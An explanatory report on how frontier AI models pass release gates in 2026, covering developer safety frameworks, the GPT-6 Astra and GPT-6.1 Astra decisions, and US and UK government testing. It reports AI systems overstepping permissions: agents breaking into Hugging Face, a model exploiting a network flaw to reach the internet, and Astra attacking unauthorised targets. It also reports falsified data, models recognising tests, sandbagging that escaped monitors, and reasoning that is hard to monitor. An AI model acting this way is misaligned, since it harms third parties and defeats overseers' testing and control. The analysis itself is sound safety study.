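# What stands between a frontier technology and its public release

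## From a working capability to public access

A frontier technology is a new and unusually capable system. Its release begins with a working capability, meaning that the system performs its function for its developer, whether or not anyone else may use it. It ends with general release, when any ordinary customer or member of the public can have it. Months or years can separate the two, and several groups act in that time: the developer's safety staff, government testers, security authorities, regulators, and the people who set the price and find the computing capacity. A release gate is a decision that one of these groups has to make before access widens, and only some gates bind the developer.

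Much of the public argument about release in 2026 concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, especially those of two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Who decides at each step

Developers usually release a working model to their own staff first. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system is already doing real work, often with fewer of the safeguards that limit misuse or unsafe behaviour, such as training to refuse harmful requests. Employees may use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. The system may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as permission to change experimental code or launch training runs.

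The developer usually decides on this step alone, and outsiders learn little about how it does so. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies have become more open about external releases, but their protocols for internal releases remain largely unknown. This matters because companies often use their most advanced systems internally first.

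The next stage is limited access, in which selected outside organisations use the system before everyone else. Normally the developer picks them, as Anthropic did with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Who picks the testers affects what anyone learns from this stage, because testers have a reason to keep quiet if they expect to lose access after publishing an embarrassing result. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose the early users.

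In June 2026, an outside party did gain a say in who could use a new model, though it was not a neutral board. At the request of the Trump administration, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

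General release is again the developer's decision, unless a law gives someone else a role in it. It can be much harder to undo than the earlier steps. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but once the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are on other people's computers, nobody can recall them. For example, in 2022 Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion, an image generator, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that they leaked after 12 days.

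A developer can hold a model at one of these steps and let it through at another. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It had also moved the start of pre-training, the first large phase of training, for its next model from November to January. It adopted a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help improve later ones. Customers would directly notice only the pause in general release.

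### Gates that developers set, accept or must obey

The practical difference between kinds of gate is who can lift them. A developer can waive a gate it sets for itself. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI had set that bar itself, whereas in aviation, Ziosi and colleagues point out, the Federal Aviation Administration rather than individual companies sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

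A gate is voluntary when a developer lets an outside body test its model without being legally required to. Testing a model's capabilities and safeguards before release is called pre-deployment evaluation. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes CAISI as the AI industry's main point of contact in government. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.

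CAISI, a centre within the standards agency NIST, now has a longer name, which is the title of the NIST web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name matches the wording of a presidential directive for agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware describes in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). NIST still uses the old abbreviation for its assessments.

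NIST has announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for CAISI to evaluate their models before deployment, and Executive Order 14409 calls for certain developers to submit models for review voluntarily. CAISI's page lists tasks including guidelines, voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but it does not list a power to stop a release.

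If Altman described the GPT-5.6 arrangement correctly, officials were deciding on each customer in turn, which is close to licensing in effect even though the arrangement was called voluntary. Classifying such an arrangement as voluntary or mandatory requires knowing what would have happened if the company had refused, which is hard to tell from outside.

A legal gate binds developers whether or not they agree to it. The clearest example is medicine, where a company may not sell a drug until a regulator approves it. Recent AI laws rely more on duties to assess, document and report. Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, found that obligations apply mainly when a system reaches outside users. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do cover internal use, but both leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, so a developer cannot be sure when the laws cover its own use of a model.

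A measure that a company adopts voluntarily can later become a legal requirement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation alongside steps that Anthropic, the company Amodei heads, has already taken on its own. One of those steps is the 14-day wait, which is shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's framework would also let regulators block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. If legislators adopted it, a company could no longer quietly change its mind about an internal hold, as it can today.

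### Why the length of a step says little about the delay

A release can have several requirements but be delayed by only one of them. In an invented example, a model works today, but three things remain before general release: 42 days of safety testing, 30 days of access for government evaluators, and 56 days to provide enough computing capacity to serve the public.

If each step has to finish before the next begins, the three take 42 + 30 + 56 = 128 days. If all three start today and run in parallel, they are done on day 56, when the longest one finishes.

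If the government evaluators finish in 10 days instead of 30, the release comes 20 days earlier when the steps run in series. When they run in parallel, the release date stays the same, because the computers for the model aren't ready until day 56. The faster review only increases the time to spare from 26 days to 46.

The critical path is the chain of steps that sets the earliest possible release date. Shortening a step outside it does not bring that date forward. Real releases tend to run some steps in sequence and others in parallel. For example, the government review may have to wait until safety testing ends, because the evaluators want to see the finished safeguards, while engineers install capacity at the same time. Testing and review then take 72 days together, longer than the 56 days for capacity, so the review is on the critical path. Cutting the review by 20 days would bring the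 release forward by only 16, because installing capacity would still take 56 days.

| Arrangement | Release if the review takes 30 days | Release if it takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps in series | Day 128 | Day 108 |
| All three steps in parallel | Day 56 | Day 56 |
| Review after safety testing, capacity alongside | Day 72 | Day 56 |

The complaint that a government review "takes a month" can be accurate even if the review caused none of the delay. Whether it did depends on what else the release was waiting for and which steps had to finish before others could start.

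Running everything in parallel can also waste work. In the process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, a developer that finds an unacceptable risk adds safeguards and assesses the system again, as often as necessary. Suppose that the model in the example fails its safety test on day 42, the repair takes 14 days, and the second test takes another 42. Safety testing then ends on day 98 and becomes the critical path. The government evaluators finished on day 30, but they evaluated the model before the repair and may have to start again. Running both evaluations at once is reasonable if the developer expects the model to pass its safety test, but a developer that expects it to fail may do better to delay the government review.

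### The two errors a gate can make

A pre-release review can let a harmful product through or hold back a useful one. A stricter standard prevents some harmful releases but also holds back more useful products. Better information can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time, and people go without a useful product in the meantime, even if it is eventually approved.

People usually notice the harm from a released product more readily than the benefit lost by withholding one. The harm has victims, a date and a product name, and a journalist or a court can trace it to whoever approved the release. The people an unreleased product would have helped generally do not know it, and neither does anyone else. An official or safety manager who expects blame for a harmful release therefore has a reason to wait longer than the balance of harm and benefit justifies.

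Gates may not generally be too strict. A company loses sales by waiting, while much of the harm from misuse falls on other people, so it has an incentive to make its gates too lenient. Whether a gate is too strict or too lenient presumably depends on who controls it.

Some harmful decisions are hard to see. Kwon and Casper note that user reports, outside researchers, the press and competitors all supply evidence about a system once it reaches customers, but that internal deployment produces no such signals. Released systems can also cause harm slowly. Ziosi and colleagues describe effects that build up across many conversations over months, which a test of short exchanges can easily miss.

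### A historical example: GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, is very weak by present standards, but its release is still useful to study because OpenAI planned it in stages and published its reasons. In a staged release, the developer makes a system available step by step and uses the intervals to watch for misuse and study possible harms. These intervals have no standard length. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says substantial research takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

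OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes and treated size as a rough guide to risk, since larger versions tended to write more coherently. It released the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in February 2019, then the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), attributes the nine-month delay to the fear that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts.

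Four research institutions meanwhile studied the model under an early form of limited access, which required extensive negotiation over legal terms. In August OpenAI reported that its partners at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. (A human had picked some of the samples.) Software for detecting machine-written text reached an accuracy in the low to mid-90s per cent, but OpenAI thought practical use would need at least 99.9%. Solaiman and colleagues, however, monitored public forums and found that people discussing misuse rarely acted on it and showed little technical skill. This monitoring could not rule out efforts at misuse by states or sophisticated criminals.

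The low level of visible misuse doesn't clearly show whether the nine-month delay was worthwhile. The danger may have been small to begin with, or withholding the largest version may have kept it away from people who would have abused it. Withholding it was in any case becoming less effective. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would no longer stop a motivated actor.

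By November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". Press coverage, unusually, acknowledged that withholding the model might have been a mistake. The Next Web headlined its 2019 article *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* and added in the headline that it was out now.

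## How developers decide whether a model is safe to release

The leading AI developers have written down how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy. These documents rely largely on if-then rules: if a model turns out to be capable of something dangerous, the company must have certain protections working before it goes any further.

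### From a candidate model to a signature

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only employees will use, if they are a substantial advance, and older models that the company wants to offer on new terms, such as by publishing the weights. Because a model keeps changing during training, OpenAI first chooses a saved copy, called a checkpoint, to test. The results hold only if the released model is similar to that checkpoint.

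Testers then try to match the most dangerous performance a skilled attacker could get from the model. Because refusals would hide its abilities, they use a version that almost never refuses, and they run it at its highest settings with the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and decides in advance what score would suggest a dangerous level of ability. If it wants more evidence, it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts.

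The next step is to compare the results with written thresholds. These concern only severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework has two levels, High and Critical, in three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a human |
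| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

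OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at its High level. For a model at its Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Its policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough for Critical.

Developers test safeguards against both malicious users and misaligned models, which take harmful actions that nobody asked for. To guard against malicious users, a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, or restrict who gets access. OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and sets a pass mark. These measurements cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

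OpenAI staff make the case for release in two documents, a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, which the company says parallel those in Anthropic's policy. The Safeguards Report lists the protections against each way harm could occur and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI later extended this documentation to training. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report of November 2026, the company uses "safety cases", structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepts that this slows its releases.

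The reports go to a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff, which recommends a decision. The chief executive or a designee, who is also responsible for the company's revenue, then makes the decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for their advice. A committee of the board can review the decision, and only the board can reverse it.

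### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company should commit in advance to pausing development or release if its safeguards aren't ready, until they are. Without that commitment, a failed test has no fixed consequence, and the company decides how to respond when stopping is most expensive.

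In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, and dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

That exception has some justification, because if a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the world may get the same dangerous capability with weaker protections. OpenAI has a similar clause, which lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. But frontier companies are usually close together, so an exception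 for close competition could apply most of the time. Anthropic did pause its general releases by the end of November 2026, but by then the old pledge no longer required it to.

### GPT-6 Astra: 27 days from warning to release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that after several days of tests it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

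OpenAI paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet a new set of security controls, and continued the others under closer monitoring. It had already paused some training after a separate incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI disclosed on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.) The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

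OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and gave the evidence for it. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Starting from an ordinary user account, it also gained full control of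 a well-defended operating system.

The same document contains the case for release. On a set of requests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as classifiers that check the conversation, were meant to catch some of the requests the model failed to refuse. OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face incident, giving models extremely hard hacking tasks and planting a honeypot, an easier target that they had no permission to attack. Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the honeypot in more than half of the runs, while Astra never did.

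OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, but kept its most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Defenders were to get wider access later through the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction also prevents agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

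OpenAI said it had held up parts of Astra's development and release "over the past several weeks", but outsiders can't work out how many of the 27 days were delay without knowing when OpenAI would otherwise have released the model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model held back for its behaviour

On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the unauthorised behaviour that Beaumont reported. The model had failed internal tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

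Astra crossed OpenAI's highest capability threshold, and the company released it within a month because it judged the safeguards sufficient. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the safeguard in doubt was the model's own behavior. The Preparedness Framework lets the company argue that a model is safe because it reliably follows instructions, but this argument fails if the model oversteps them to finish a task. Monitoring might catch some of the damage, but OpenAI had written four weeks earlier that monitoring cannot replace good alignment. Developers can probably expect more delays of this kind. A model that behaves badly may need retraining rather than the extra safeguards that can make a highly capable model acceptable.

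On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings to get limited access to the internet. ITHome reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

### Tests that have to fit the launch

A company that has set a launch date has a reason to cut safety testing short. Press reports in 2025 claimed that OpenAI had done so. The company replied that it had struck "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In the framework it published that April, OpenAI gave a fuller defence, saying that it was now improving its models more often, with less new training each time, and so needed automated tests that could keep up. Because such tests measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability, OpenAI also planned occasional slower studies to check them.

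Since then OpenAI has added checks before release. Astra had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and their use was restricted at first. Outside testers still got very little time. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, Apollo Research had three days to look for deception and sabotage, and had fast access to the model on two of those days.

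Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo declined to treat the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing window was short and Astra often seemed to detect that it was being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

Astra writes out its reasoning before it acts, in a "chain of thought" that testers can read. At the model's highest effort setting, the reasoning included a reference to being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. At the next setting down, it did so in 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, testers learn little about how it will behave with customers.

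OpenAI tried to keep the models from recognising a test by making it look like ordinary work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and simulated how Astra and Sol would have continued them. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, more than three times Sol's rate. When OpenAI left out every case in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

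That is fairly good evidence that Astra's better record is not due only to spotting tests. But the correction removes only cases where a model wrote down its suspicion, and OpenAI also found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does. Spotting tests might also explain some of Astra's bad behavior. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra sometimes attacked targets it had no permission to touch, and the testers could not yet tell whether it did so only because it had noticed that the targets weren't real.

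The same problem affects tests of capability. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, could score below a threshold that it should cross. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing, at least when testers told it to. OpenAI proposes either finding a test method that overcomes sandbagging or making a cautiously high estimate of the model's true capability.

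The essay *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment may be a warning sign. It also disputes OpenAI's claim that Astra cannot hide one line of reasoning inside another. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

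### Rules that change as models approach them

Developers that set their own safety thresholds can also change them. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that the April 2025 version of the framework no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lay with society at large. However, OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers.

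A developer can have good reason to rewrite its framework. OpenAI published the first version of its own in 2023, when nobody had tested a model anywhere near the higher levels, so some of its guesses were bound to need correction. Stelling and colleagues object to unexplained changes. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment if the company doesn't publish a list of changes with reasons. OpenAI's 2025 version includes such a list.

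OpenAI applied its definition of Critical, unchanged since its publication sixteen months earlier, to Astra and announced that the model met it. The weak point was what OpenAI should do next. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra.

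OpenAI's rule required it to halt development only until it had specified suitable safeguards. The company could argue that it followed the rule, because it announced new controls along with the warning. OpenAI also decides which safeguards are suitable, so a halt under this rule can end as soon as the company specifies them.

### How twelve frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI tried to measure how much these documents commit companies to. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave their reasons and the passages that supported it.

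Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Because a standard borrowed from nuclear power may be too demanding for a young industry, Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. The peer ceiling was 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
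|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive responsible for risk. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" at the most important points, including whether to pause.

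The scores are for documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. The scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria come from a scheme whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. Anthropic's 34% dates from 2025, before the company dropped the pause commitment. The comparison between a typical company and the peer ceiling is probably the most useful result, because it depends least on whether aviation is the right model for AI.

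### Companies as their own judges

The common objection to this process is that developers set the standards for their own models, test the models and judge the results. The Michael Dukakis Institute raised this objection about Astra, writing that "Critical" is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". The institute praised OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest, but complained that no outsider could say how the rating compared with anything at another company.

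OpenAI can reasonably say that its judgement is not wholly private. It publishes test results for major releases, brings in outside evaluators and lets employees report breaches of the framework. It has also made decisions that set it back, such as pausing its training and withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. However, it promises outside evaluation only when it thinks a release warrants it and when testing is "available and feasible". It was willing to stop in 2026, but the people then in charge may later change their minds or leave.

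On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that every leading developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies do not lose out commercially, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). Developers would first have to demonstrate that they can monitor their systems well enough. This would be difficult for OpenAI too, because it released Astra after finding that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

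## How governments test AI models before release

Government testers in the United States and Britain examine many frontier models before release. Developers in both countries take part voluntarily and still decide when to release their models.

The United States has two arrangements. CAISI tests models for several kinds of danger under agreements with individual developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a separate procedure for models unusually capable at cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, has the main say in which models qualify.

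### The procedure in Executive Order 14409

The order, which the government published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a procedure with four steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's cyber abilities, and fix the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting other officials.
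2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is above the threshold.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the developer's secrets during that time.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

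Every step that involves a developer is optional. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The order also gives no one a right they can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to make the agencies finish on time.

The procedure covers only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, although CAISI might still test it.

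The length of the government's access was in dispute before Trump signed. According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut to 30 days a minor win for the industry, which still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory. By November, OpenAI was proposing mandatory requirements.

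### Thirty days before trusted partners, not before the public

The order places the 30 days of government access before a model's release to trusted partners, which comes earlier than its public release. Much of the reporting wrongly placed them before the public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described a programme for sharing models before their public release, with government access "for up to 30 days before release". The Croatian site tportal, relaying Axios in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, made the same error.

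A developer that plans around the wrong version could miss its launch date by weeks. If the government receives a model on day 0 and uses all 30 days, the trusted partners get it on day 30. If they then need two weeks to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, general release comes on day 44 at the earliest.

The order sets no limit on the partners' stage, which could last two days or two months. The agencies have at most 30 days but may need only a few. A developer therefore can't work out a release date from the order alone and has to agree on the length of both stages with the government.

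### What CAISI receives and what it tests

Five developers have agreements with CAISI. Those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI date from 5 May 2026, four weeks before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a government spokesperson told Axios these were continuing in updated form.

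NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that CAISI, like OpenAI's own testers, can measure abilities that refusals would hide.

CAISI looks at biosecurity as well as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Specialists from other parts of government can join its evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

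The agreements do not cover every important model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI assessed it afterwards. Such an assessment can warn users and officials, but it comes too late to affect the release.

The figure of 40 evaluations indicates how much testing CAISI does, but not how often a developer fixed or delayed a model because of what the testers found. That would be a better measure of whether the testing matters.

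### Zero Energy, a British hacking test

UK AISI publishes more detail about some of its tests. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had built as its hardest hacking test. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had three separate Windows domains, for corporate work, management and research, with protections that included encrypted internal traffic and automatic defences on each machine. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, it had no route that the designers had planted for the attacker to find.

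Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. Its task was to obtain the research domain administrator's password in the scrambled form that Windows stores. The models' safeguards were off, and the testers gave them no guidance beyond this objective.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
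| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every run it completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI also reported that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier tests.

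Several things made the task easier than an attack on a well-run company. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. The designers had also intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected services without doing so. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

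AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Better supporting software, a larger budget or human help might have made the models more successful. The test may overstate the danger to a company with alert defenders while understating what the models can do with more resources.

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Testers who have a month with a new model can't build a test like this, so they need one ready that is still hard enough. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but the public didn't learn how it performed on the hardest test until AISI published these results three months after the release.

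### How much access and time evaluators need

Hard tests are of limited use if evaluators can't see enough of the model or don't have time to run them properly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reviewed published evaluations, standards and research to work out what outside evaluators get and what they would need. They distinguish three depths of access to a model:

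| Access | What evaluators can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | They can try only a small part of all possible requests and may miss hidden behaviour |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probability of each next word, and train the model further on their own data | They might work out secrets of the model's design |
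| White-box | Inspect and change the model's internal states in full | The risk that someone copies or reconstructs the model is greatest |

Testers who can only send requests to a model have black-box access, even if that version of the model doesn't refuse any. The reduced-safeguard models that NIST describes therefore do not, by themselves, give CAISI more than black-box access. With deeper access, testers can find dangerous abilities that they would miss by only asking questions. Developers can limit the risk of theft by keeping the model on their own servers and giving evaluators a controlled connection, or by inviting them to work on site.

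Evaluators also need information from developers to tell whether a model that fails a dangerous task lacked the ability or was following a hidden instruction to refuse. Some developers share very little. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, once received only an assurance from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators more access when more is at stake. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a large jump in ability, and white-box access when the release decision depends on the evaluation. A covered frontier model would presumably call for grey-box or white-box access.

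The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about one week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have to rely on existing tests and can't fix and rerun those that fail, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

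The Code recommends 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, so the executive order's 30 days are just long enough if the government uses all of them. The 14 days that some in the industry wanted would have been half what the Code recommends. The 90 days in the draft order would have left time to design new tests, though not one as elaborate as Zero Energy.

However, longer testing has drawbacks. The developer's staff have to support the evaluators, the release may slip, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply. The extra weeks very likely make some difference, especially since the median run of Zero Energy took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, but nobody can yet quantify the benefit. Charnock and colleagues did not measure how many more dangers evaluators find in four weeks than in one.

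### GPT-5.6: thirteen days with selected customers

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a government-requested preview before the agencies had finished designing their procedure. According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, the request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Altman announced it to staff on 24 June 2026. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

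The preview began two days later, on 26 June, and OpenAI shared the details of its vetted partners with the authorities. It had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, according to a Reuters story in TechCentral. OpenAI released the models to the public 13 days into the preview, on 9 July.

The order's 30 days are for government access before any partner has the model. Selected partners were using GPT-5.6 throughout its 13-day preview, so the preview belonged to the later stage, for which the order sets no limit.

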